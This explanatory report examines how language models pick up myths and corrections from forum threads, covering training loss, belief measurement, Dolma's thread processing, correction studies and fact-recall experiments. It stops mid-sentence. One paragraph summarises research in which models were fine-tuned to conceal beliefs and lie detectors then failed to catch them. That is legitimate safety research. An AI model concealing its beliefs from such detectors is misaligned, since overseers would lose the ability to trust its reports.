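# How language models acquire beliefs from comment threads that mix myths and rebuttals

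## Comment threads, training text and what it means for a model to believe a claim

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and its answers to factual questions reflect what that writing contained. A good deal of the web is argument. In forums and under articles, people confidently state popular falsehoods, and some readers agree while others object, with or without evidence. In this report, a myth is a false claim that many people repeat confidently, and a rebuttal is any reply that disputes one.

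Such an exchange puts the myth and the correction side by side in the training text, often in nearly the same words, because denying a claim usually requires repeating it. Whether the model later answers with the myth or the correction may depend on how often each one occurs, how developers split the discussion into documents, what the rebuttals contain, what kind of site they come from, and later training. Researchers have studied these influences mostly by using invented claims and further training finished models, because repeating a full training run with a few threads altered is expensive. Their results apply to real comment threads by analogy, more closely in some cases than in others.

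### A constructed thread

The thread below is constructed. Its subject is the common belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis.

| Comment | Replies to | Text | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Everyone knows this. Stop now or you will regret it at fifty. | Myth |
| 2 | 1 | This. My grandfather did it all his life and his hands were wrecked. | Agreement with an anecdote |
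| 3 | 1 | Yep, my mum always told me the same. | Agreement |
| 4 | 1 | No, it doesn't. | Bare denial |
| 5 | 3 | Imagine being an adult and still believing this. | Rude denial |
| 6 | 1 | It doesn't cause arthritis. The pop comes from gas bubbles in the joint fluid, not from bones grinding, so nothing wears away. | Rebuttal with a replacement fact and a reason |
| 7 | 6 | There is a 2011 study of 215 people aged 50 to 89. The knuckle crackers had no more arthritis in their hands than anyone else. | Rebuttal that cites a study |

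In a bare denial, the writer calls the claim false without giving the true claim or a reason. The rude denial also lacks both and adds an insult. A replacement fact is the true claim that a rebuttal gives in place of the myth. In this thread, it is the claim about gas bubbles.

The study in the last comment is real. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis* (2011), deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano surveyed 135 people with osteoarthritis of the hand and 80 without it, all of whom had had an X-ray of the right hand within a five-year period. Of those with the disease, 18.0% cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without it, a difference well within chance. The researchers also multiplied daily frequency by years of habit to get a total in "crack-years", and found no relation to arthritis at any of the three joint types for which they had enough data. The evidence is modest,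 because the participants had probably been X-rayed for symptoms and they reported the habit from memory. The result matches an earlier study of 300 people, in which 16% of both crackers and non-crackers had the disease, although the crackers had more hand swelling and a weaker grip. *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), an evidence review in The Journal of Family Practice, also concludes that it doesn't, but adds that trying to pop a knuckle can injure soft tissue. On present evidence, the claim that cracking causes arthritis is false, but these studies don't establish that cracking is harmless.

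The rebuttal about gas bubbles reaches the right conclusion for a weak reason. Bubbles in the joint fluid are the usual explanation of the noise, but Snopes' *Does Cracking Your Knuckles Cause Arthritis?* describes a dispute of more than sixty years about exactly what makes the sound. Even if bubbles do cause it, that wouldn't show that cracking is safe. deWeber and colleagues point out that collapsing bubbles wear down ship propellers and could, in theory, thin cartilage too. The evidence against the myth comes from comparing people's hands. A model trained on this comment is exposed to a true claim supported by a poor reason, which is probably not rare in real threads.

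### What the training rewards

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next token and "banana" a low one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training process then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, or weights, that determine its output) so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time.

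The quantity that this adjustment lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding text)

and the loss for a document is the average over its tokens. Take the opening post of the constructed thread, and suppose for simplicity that "arthritis" is one token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.05 after "Cracking your knuckles causes", the loss at that point is 3.00. If the model gives it 0.60, the loss is 0.51. The formula has no term for whether knuckle cracking does cause arthritis. All that counts is what the commenter wrote next.

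The same holds for the rebuttals. When the sixth commenter writes "It doesn't cause arthritis", the loss is lower the more probability the model gave to "doesn't". Over the whole thread, the best predictor therefore gives a high probability to the myth when the commenter says that everyone knows it, and to the correction when the commenter talks about joint fluid. Where the preceding text doesn't distinguish the two kinds of commenter, the loss is lowest when the model gives each version a probability equal to its share of the text, which is frequency matching.

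*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a well-trained base model (one that has only been pretrained) should produce certain errors even if its training text contains none. Pretraining teaches a model to estimate the distribution of text that people write. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no factual errors, but it would estimate that distribution very badly. Myths in the training text are another source of errors.

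*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls errors of that second origin imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood under the training text, and contrasts them with ordinary failures of learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123, about a tenth of the right answer, and a closer fit to the training text should fix that kind of error. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the same model answered that "you may develop arthritis", which a closer fit might make worse. On the paper's 817 questions, the best model was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models in most model families did worst. Question selection could explain part of that pattern, since *TruthfulQA* kept questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. The models are also long out of date, but the knuckle-cracking answer still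 shows the mechanism producing the same myth that appears in the constructed thread.

Training usually continues after pretraining. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. It often includes a procedure in which people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the ones they rated higher. Raters can favour true answers, so the truth of an answer can affect training at this stage. But raters judge truth by their own opinions, and one who thinks that knuckle cracking causes arthritis will favour answers that say so.

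### Four ways to measure a belief

Here, a model's "belief" means its tendency to treat a claim as true, which does not imply that the model has experience or awareness. Researchers measure this tendency in four main ways, and the results do not always agree.

The first is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the true and the false statement. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has read "Cracking your knuckles" and continues as follows:

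- "causes arthritis": 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010
- "does not cause arthritis": 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.004

The myth gets 0.010 out of a total of 0.014, or 71%. Lin and colleagues scored their multiple-choice questions in much the same way, as the share of likelihood that fell on the true reference answers. This method is flawed because length and phrasing affect the result, along with anything one would want to call belief. Here, the true sentence has four factors and the false one has two.

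A yes-or-no question avoids much of this. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose to ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, do the same for dissent, and define the strength of belief as

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If "yes" and "yeah" together get a probability of 0.30, "no" and "nope" get 0.20, and evasions and irrelevant replies get the remaining 0.50, the credence in the myth is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If the same question follows a paragraph in the style of a medical journal, assent might fall to 0.05 and dissent rise to 0.45, for a credence of 0.10. Both numbers are correct measurements of the same model, so a single figure for a base model means little without the text around the question. Assistants raise another difficulty. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase,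 Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing with near certainty that it is 80% sure. It is unclear which of the two methods post-trained models use.

Grading free answers comes closer to what users see. People, or a second model, read what the model writes and judge whether it asserts the myth. The results depend heavily on how the graders treat evasive answers. Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as truthful, so their best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) discarded ambiguous answers, which makes the comparison cleaner but hides how often the model hedged.

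A model could also recite a claim without using it, so some researchers test decisions that depend on the claim. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, without mentioning the claim, and checked which temperature the code used. For the knuckle myth, a researcher could ask for a hand-care leaflet for pianists and check whether it warns against cracking knuckles.

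Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's decisions are consistent with a single degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, which asked for a probability, a plain decision, or a decision under stated stakes. One bet, for example, gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not, so it was worth taking above a probability of one third. They then fitted a statistical model that explained all 16 responses to a case with one hidden number, the degree of belief, and assumed that the chance of each decision rose steadily with that number. This worked well for the most capable language models. Beliefs inferred from some responses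 ranked held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, and in the best models a single stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were noisier and changed their decisions when the same stakes were presented as a bet instead of a threshold. The evidence for every case was in the prompt, so the experiment supports attributing beliefs to strong models but does not show that claims absorbed from training text behave as consistently.

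The last method uses a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's internal activity as it processes them. It is hard to know which property the probe has learned to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein report that probes with over 80% accuracy on plain statements fell to between 40 and 60% on a set of common facts once the data included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". They also warn that, on the well-settled facts that researchers use for training, truth coincides with other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe. A myth is false but widely believed, so a probe that had learned to detect popularity would misjudge the very claims that a study of comment threads needs to test.

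Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to conceal something. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the concealed belief. Detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, where 0.50 is chance. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

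Disagreement between measures of belief can be informative. One model tested by Slocum and colleagues used a false law of gravity from its fine-tuning to solve physics problems, yet identified the same law as an error when they asked it to criticise a text. Belief depth is how widely a learned claim spreads and how well it survives challenge, and no single question can measure both.

### The dispute over the word

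Some philosophers and computer scientists object to saying that language models have beliefs, because a model only predicts sequences and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses goals with means. Natural selection favoured reproduction, not accuracy, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model trained to predict text could likewise come to track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. Whether models do this is an empirical matter, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent when claims are rephrased or logically combined, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein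 accept that models may not meet them.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a more specific objection, which that reply does not answer. They grant, for the sake of argument, that models represent the world, but they argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Imagination is different, since someone who imagines being a head chef has made no error. The internal states of a base model are defective only when they predict text badly. Even an accurate picture of the world inside the model would be there to serve prediction, and a false picture that predicted equally well would be just as good. On this view, a base model that repeats the knuckle myth in one context and the correction in another has made no error, because its training text contradicts itself too. Post-training for truthfulness can change what the states are for, and so can training on text that developers chose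 because it is true, but training on text that merely happens to be true would not. They conclude that base models as such generally lack beliefs, while suitably trained assistants may have them.

The two papers differ mainly on whether belief depends on what a state does or on what it is supposed to do. A perfect probe result could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein but not Hofweber and colleagues.

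It is also unclear whose beliefs they would be. Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model starts with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and that the context determines the beliefs of a hypothetical author. Hase and colleagues compare this view of the model as a simulator with two others, in which the model is an agent with its own views or a database whose builders are responsible for its contradictions. They think that post-training makes models more like agents but say that nobody knows by how much.

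A less strict tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributes beliefs wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* and found only limited belief-like qualities in the small models of the time, which gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions less than 70% of the time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the same definition but warns that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found that conversational pressure alone could make the models they tested abandon basic facts, though some newer ones resisted for longer. Smolin and Wilder supply the best evidence that models do have beliefs, but they concede that a sceptic could accept all of it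 and still refuse to use the word "belief".

The predictive sense of belief is enough for studying comment threads, where the question is whether, and under what conditions, a model repeats the myth to someone who asks about their knuckles. The objection from Hofweber and colleagues is still a practical reason not to expect one settled opinion from a base model, and to be careful about treating its contradictions as faults.

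### Claims in the weights and claims in the prompt

A model can repeat a claim from a comment thread for two reasons. Training on the thread may have changed the model's weights, in which case the claim can surface in any later conversation. Or a search tool may have fetched the thread and put it in the prompt. Researchers call this second kind of claim "in context", and the model loses it once the text is no longer in the prompt.

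In 2024, one of Google's new AI Overviews, short machine-written answers above its search results, recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice, "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" in the sauce, to a Reddit comment and connected it with Google's reported yearly payment to Reddit. The error probably came from search results supplied to the model, though it looked as if the model had learned a joke in training and taken it for fact. According to Google's own account, *AI Overviews*, the feature does not simply generate text from training data but works with the search ranking systems and draws on top web results, which for some queries included sarcastic or trolling forum posts. Google's remedies fit that explanation. It limited the use of satire and user-generated content in the answers and blocked the feature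 for some kinds of query. These changes affect what reaches the model or when it answers, and do not require the model to unlearn anything.

In June, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described the advice to put glue on pizza as persistent. 9to5Google reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza returned the recommendation again, this time citing news articles about the original blunder. Journalists had repeated the false claim in order to mock it, and the system extracted the claim from their articles. Something similar might happen when a model trains on rebuttals, but the glue case isn't evidence that it does, because the system got the articles through search. The joke could also have been in the model's weights. To find out what a model has learned from a thread, an experimenter has to switch off search, keep the thread out of the prompt, and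 ask the question again.

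## How a comment thread is turned into training documents

Developers have to turn a branching comment thread into training documents, each of which is a single sequence of tokens. For the knuckle-cracking thread, they have to decide which comments to keep, which ones belong in the same document, and in what order. These choices matter because the model predicts each token from the text before it. It can learn that people dispute the myth if "No, it doesn't" comes after it in the same document, but if that reply is a separate document, the model can learn only that people write those words.

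Few developers describe this step. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents it for an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. The Reddit part of the corpus comes from 378 million posts written between December 2005 and March 2023, which the team obtained through Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit. It contains about 80 billion tokens, a little under 3% of the corpus. Posts on Reddit are either submissions, which open a discussion, or comments, which reply to the submission or to another comment.

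### Flattening the tree

The team tried three thread formats. In the atomic format, every submission and every comment is a separate document, with no sign of the thread it came from. The partial-thread format joins comments into short dialogues, up to a maximum depth, and keeps the submission as a separate document. The full-thread format puts the submission and all the comments below it in one document, indented like computer code to show which comment answers which.

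To choose between them, the team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters for 150 billion tokens and compared them on standard tests. In one of these, HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. Others cover physical common sense, school science, reading comprehension and what a pronoun refers to. The team also tracked how well each model predicted various collections of text. Models trained on the atomic format did best on the tests.

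None of the tests covered disputed claims, so a model could do well on every test and still answer that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. The models were also small, and the team warns that design choices made at that size may not suit larger ones.

Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting of joined threads hurt the models, perhaps because it added undesirable text such as short and repeated comments, but they left the question to future work. If the short comments were the cause, the result is not evidence that keeping a reply next to the post it answers is harmful.

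Other developers have kept more of the conversation. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) turned 3.7 billion Reddit comments into 727 million examples, each consisting of a reply and the chain of comments leading up to it. The chatbot in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) was likewise trained to write each comment given the thread above it. Its data had 56.8 billion tokens of comments to predict and 88.8 billion tokens of context. For OPT, a model released in 2022, Meta started from the same Reddit data but kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which reportedly shrank the data by 66%.

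The table applies these formats to the constructed thread, with comment 1 as the submission and before any filtering.

| Format | What the thread becomes | Myth and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Seven documents | All separate |
| Partial threads | The opening post, and short dialogues such as comments 6 and 7 | Myth separate from every rebuttal |
| Full thread | One document | All together |
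| Longest chain | Comments 1, 3 and 5, or comments 1, 6 and 7 | Together, but from one branch only |
| Each reply with the comments above it | Six examples | Together, with the myth as context in all six |

Under the longest-chain format, the training document's content depends largely on chance, because two chains tie at three comments. One contains the myth, an agreement and an insult, while the other contains the myth, a reason why it is false and a study.

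The atomic format does more damage to the rebuttals than to the myth. The opening post names both knuckle cracking and arthritis, so it makes sense on its own. The bare denial and the rude denial lose their subject. The comment about gas bubbles denies that "it" causes arthritis but never mentions knuckles. Of the four rebuttals, only the one that cites a study is clear without the thread. The two agreements also lose their subject, so the myth loses its visible support. This is a single constructed example, but people who reply to a post can generally leave out what the post has already said.

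Joined comments can still be separated. The models in the Dolma test processed 2,048 tokens at a time, fewer than many busy threads contain. *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) describes cutting threads from the forum Flashback into records of at most 400 tokens, so a rebuttal could easily end up in a different record from the myth. Flashback users can, however, quote the post they are answering, and the records keep the quotations. A rebuttal that quotes the myth will therefore appear with it in any document, but the quotation also repeats the myth.

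### What the filters remove

Dolma excludes comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, and documents longer than 40,000. Everything in the constructed thread is far below these minimums. The opening post has 102 characters, the bare denial 15, and the two longest rebuttals 126 each. All seven comments together have 521 characters, just over the minimum for a single comment.

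The 500-character minimum, roughly 85 words, removes short statements of the myth as well as short denials such as "No, it doesn't". The rebuttals that pass often include a reason, but long anecdotes supporting the myth, such as the story of a grandfather's ruined hands, pass too. The Reddit documents in the finished corpus average about 190 words.

The next filter removes comments whose upvotes minus downvotes come to less than three. The team uses it because low scores are more common deep inside a thread and on content that leads to emotional arguments. Neither reason concerns whether a comment is true. In the constructed thread, the only comment that cites a study is a reply to a reply, so it is deeper than the myth and would be more likely to be removed.

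Two classifiers, trained on forum comments that people had labelled as insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful, then score each sentence for toxicity. The team deleted individual sentences that scored above a threshold from web pages, and filtered Reddit the same way. A long, angry rebuttal could therefore lose its insults and keep its argument. The rude denial in the constructed thread might remain, because it is contemptuous but contains no offensive words.

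Deduplication removes documents that are identical to earlier ones. The team wanted to reduce "copypasta", text that users paste repeatedly as a joke. If the length limit didn't already exclude "No, it doesn't.", deduplication would keep only one copy from all of Reddit, however many people had written it, but would keep every new wording of the myth.

Forum discussions can also reach a corpus as ordinary web pages, and Dolma has different rules for those. The team removed both repeated documents and repeated paragraphs from them, and the paragraph step took out 18.7% of the paragraphs left at that stage. A stock denial could therefore be removed because the same line appeared elsewhere, while the more distinctive myth above it stayed. It is unknown how often this happens. For its later Olmo 3 models, the institute rewrote Reddit text as well as filtering it.

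### How often people correct a false post, and how well

Most measurements of real rebuttals come from Twitter, now X, during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter*, Ma, He and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to find 1.5 million tweets that made false claims about the vaccines. Only about 269,000 of them were open to replies from everyone and had received at least one. Of the two million replies to these tweets, 35% disputed the claim. Among tweets with roughly 3 to 50 replies, 76% had at least one rebuttal.

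These figures are probably somewhat too high. Insults to the author and requests for a reference both counted as rebuttals. Another classifier labelled the replies, and in testing about one in six of those it marked as rebuttals were something else. Even so, it seems that most unchallenged false posts get no replies at all, and that somebody tends to object once a discussion starts.

Rebuttals are spread unevenly across tweets. Compared with the tweets that had the lowest share of rebuttals among their replies, those with the highest share used about twice as many angry words and 29% fewer health terms. A calm falsehood that uses medical terms seems more likely to go uncorrected, although the comparison doesn't show that the vocabulary is the cause.

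When people do object, most of them give no grounds. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, collected 754 rebuttals of 238 tweets, which claimed, for example, that the vaccines contained microchips or altered DNA. Two students labelled them by hand:

| Property | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any supporting evidence | 181 | 24% |
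| Explicitly rejects the claim or its author | 588 | 78% |
| Rude | 288 | 38% |
| Neutral in tone | 415 | 55% |
| Polite | 51 | 7% |

Any supporting words or sentences counted as evidence, and nobody had to check that they were true, so the comment about gas bubbles would have qualified. By that standard, half of the rebuttals in the constructed thread contain evidence, about twice the share in the real Twitter sample.

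These percentages describe the kind of reply that a length filter would remove from training text. Twitter limited ordinary posts to 280 characters at the time, so practically none of these rebuttals would have met Dolma's minimum length for a comment. The long Reddit comments that pass the filter may well contain more evidence, but these studies did not measure them.

A rebuttal can also draw replies. *Corrective or Backfire* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 14% of some 255,000 rebuttals of vaccine myths received a direct reply. Two students labelled a random sample of 601 such replies and found that 213 sided with the rebuttal, 218 with the myth and 170 with neither. In a document that keeps the whole exchange, a reply to a correction is therefore about as likely to defend the myth as to accept the correction. Evidence and politeness were somewhat more common in rebuttals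 that drew agreement than in those that drew renewed belief in the myth.

People also keep some of their doubts to themselves. Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, showed 150 Australian students 20 posts each, half of them false, and asked whether they believed the claims and whether they would comment. The students tended to judge posts false, but they were more reluctant to dispute a claim they disbelieved than to endorse one they believed. Their disputes were right more often than their endorsements. The students had no real audience to offend, but if real commenters behave the same way, a thread overstates how widely its readers agree with a myth, and its rebuttals, though fewer, are more reliable than its agreements.

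By 2026, many X users were asking a chatbot to check claims. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled public requests to Grok, the platform's AI assistant, from January and February of that year. The requests concerned 29,294 posts, of which 3.3% displayed a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. Even if all of those notes had been on posts that Grok judged false, they would have covered only about a tenth of such posts. Grok answered far more often, but only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Rebuttals like these are now part of the public threads that developers may collect, so a new model could be learning from an older model's verdicts.

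Those verdicts also show that a challenge to a post is weak evidence that the post is wrong. Where Grok gave a clear answer, it judged 51% of the questioned posts to be true. Grok can be wrong, but a second AI system agreed with at least four in five of its judgments in a sample.

### Whether votes track accuracy

If votes favoured true claims, Dolma's threshold would filter out some false ones. Voting could work this way. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, a review of research on patient forums, describes Reddit's voting system as a way for users to move good advice up a thread and poor advice down.

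The most direct evidence is moderately encouraging. *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* (Bond and Garrett, 2023) examined political news posts from 2016 to 2018 under which a commenter had linked to a fact-check. Posts rated "true" had an average score of 3,510, compared with 1,770 for those rated "false". The fact-checking comments averaged 42 votes when they confirmed a claim and 27 when they refuted one.

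This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't see when people voted. A fact-check may have changed the votes, or popular posts may have attracted more fact-checks. The sample also leaves out claims so plainly true or false that nobody looked them up. The gap between the averages is large, but both are hundreds of times higher than three, so a threshold that low would do little to separate true posts from false ones, even if the same pattern held for comments.

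Voters may also vote without checking the content. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked the browsing of Reddit users and found that, for 73% of the posts they voted on, they voted before opening either the content or the comments. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains that Reddit ranked comments by score against others at the same level and by default displayed only 200 of them, even when a post had thousands. A late correction in a busy thread could therefore miss the vote threshold because few people saw it.

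Voters on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange also respond to cues other than the text. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that voters favoured that answer even more strongly after it was marked than before, especially when there were many answers, although its quality hadn't changed. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2, so a developer might often select different answers depending on which of the two they used to judge quality.

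A high score on the knuckle myth might reflect little more than how many readers had heard it from family. Votes may contain some information about accuracy, at least for political news, but filtering comments by votes doesn't check whether they are true.

### What is known about commercial training sets

The Dolma team also surveyed what other developers had disclosed about their data. Meta reported that Stack Exchange pages made up 2% of the training mixture for its first LLaMA model. Google listed "conversational data" among the sources for PaLM 2 without giving an amount. OpenAI mentioned the internet and third-party providers as sources for GPT-4. The team wrote that it knew "next to nothing" about Anthropic's Claude. These models all date from 2023, so the survey is better evidence of how little companies disclosed then than of what current models are trained on.

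Licensing deals show at least that companies want forum text. In 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, the deal that 404 Media connected with the glue recipe, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with Reddit in May. Both deals gave the companies access to Reddit's posts through its data interface, which they can use for live search as well as training. Outsiders can't tell from a licence fee which threads a company trained on, how it divided them into documents, or which comments it filtered out. A researcher who finds the knuckle myth in a commercial model's answers therefore usually can't check whether a rebuttal appeared beside the myth in the training text.

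## How repeated statements become stored facts

Because commercial training sets are mostly secret, researchers who study how a claim gets into a model's weights often write the training text themselves. They invent people, countries or events so that the model can't have learned the answers from earlier text, and they control how often each fact appears and in what words. Nothing in the text contradicts these facts. Training raises the probability of an invented birthday just as it would for a real one, or for the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The results should therefore apply to myths too, at least when nothing in the training text contradicts them.

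### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each person had a short biography with one sentence per attribute, drawn from about 50 templates. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had seen only biographies of the second half, so a right answer had to come from a biography.

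With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly. They predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, however, they answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. A model five times larger, which had processed every biography 1,350 times, failed too. Variation in the text made a large difference:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers to new questions |
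|---|---|
| One biography, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The researchers used probes to find out why, testing at several points in a biography whether the model's internal activity already carried each attribute. In the models trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was correct about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it was correct almost every time. The model had linked the employer to everything before it, in effect learning that someone born on a certain date who studied at a certain university works at a certain company. This link doesn't help answer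 a question that gives only the person's name. After training on five varied and shuffled biographies, the probes could read all six attributes immediately after the person's name.

If users paste a myth in identical form under hundreds of posts, a model might likewise complete the paragraph flawlessly yet fail to answer a plain question about knuckles. But people usually put the knuckle myth in their own words, as a warning, a family memory or a joke. Deduplication removes exact copies and leaves these variants, so the remaining data is close to the condition that gave 96.6%.

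The failure with single biographies is also an extreme case, because everyone in that training text had only one. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people several varied biographies, accuracy rose even for those who still had one. The model seems to learn from the well-covered people to associate facts with names, and then does the same for the others. Real training text covers many subjects well, so even a claim that appears in a single wording has a better chance than the 9.7% suggests.

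### Statements and questions together

The models in that experiment were trained on all the biographies before any questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training text, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The models first learned the answers from the questions, then connected them with the biographies of the same people, and only later learned to answer questions about people who had none in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test.

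In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning three existing models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about them, either with the biographies first or with both shuffled together. Both versions stored the biographies and learned the practice questions equally well, but the mixed version scored more than 38 percentage points higher on new questions, so the difference lay in retrieving the facts rather than storing them.

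To explain this, the researchers compared the model's internal state just before it produced a fact in a biography with its state just before it answered a question about the same fact. Successful recall depended on how similar the two states were. For people's jobs, 76% of cases passed the similarity threshold after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. Mixed training presents statements and questions together, so each update has to reduce the error on both. This pushes the model towards one internal state that works for both, whereas nothing in two-stage training requires the two states to match.

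Forum users ask whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and others answer, so a real training set probably contains the claim both as a statement and as an answer. This is less true of some thread formats, such as Dolma's atomic format, which puts a question in one document and its answers in others. The experiment also used clean, balanced facts that didn't conflict with anything the models had already learned, and the researchers leave open what happens when facts do conflict.

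### When recall appears

Models learn such facts at an uneven pace. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the biographies to track recall throughout training. They tested the model's recall of each person's facts using wordings it had not seen for that person, which rules out simple recitation, and found that learning happened in three phases.

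In the first, short phase, the model learned which answers are common overall. If 100 birth cities were equally frequent, for instance, a model that knew nothing about individuals could do no better than give each city a probability of 0.01, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. In the second phase, performance stayed at that level for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. In the third phase, the model gradually learned who was born where.

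During the plateau, the model was still developing the machinery for recall, which depends on attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position in a text to another. One step gathers the parts of a name together. Later layers use the name to look up what the weights hold about that person, and a final step picks out the attribute the sentence needs. Until these routes exist, learning from a wrong prediction about a birthplace mostly changes how the model handles irrelevant words and attaches very little to the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

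They also varied how evenly the text covered people. They ranked the people and made the probability of a biography about person number *i* proportional to

1 / *i*^α

When α = 0, everyone appears equally often. When α = 0.7, the first person appears about five times as often as the tenth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, because repeated encounters with a few people helped the model develop its recall mechanism sooner. The rarer people then took longer to learn. When training time was short or there were many people, the model still learned more overall from the uneven text. Starting with a small group and adding everyone else later worked even better.

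Popular subjects may therefore help models learn other facts, which could also help explain the celebrity effect. However, the models studied had only 44 million parameters and learned only biographies. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that similar plateaus also occur during training on ordinary text, but that the overall loss would not show them because many skills develop at once.

As soon as the model could recall facts about people in its training text, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in that text. It was less confident in these answers than in those about people in the text, but still overconfident. So when a model confidently states a falsehood, it may have learned it from a comment or produced it without any such source.

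### Gain and forgetting

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to the conditions of real pretraining. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and continued pretraining them on the original data with invented passages inserted. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, or only once.

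The probability the model assigned to the inserted facts jumped each time a passage containing them appeared, then fell as training continued on other text. With repetition, the gains accumulated faster than the losses. The jump was largest for the exact wording, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences.

The researchers measured forgetting as the share of the gain that remained. Suppose that the logarithm of a fact's probability was −8 before the first exposure, −6 at its peak after the last one, and −7 some time later. Half of the gain is left. This share fell by roughly equal amounts whenever the number of steps since the peak grew by the same factor:

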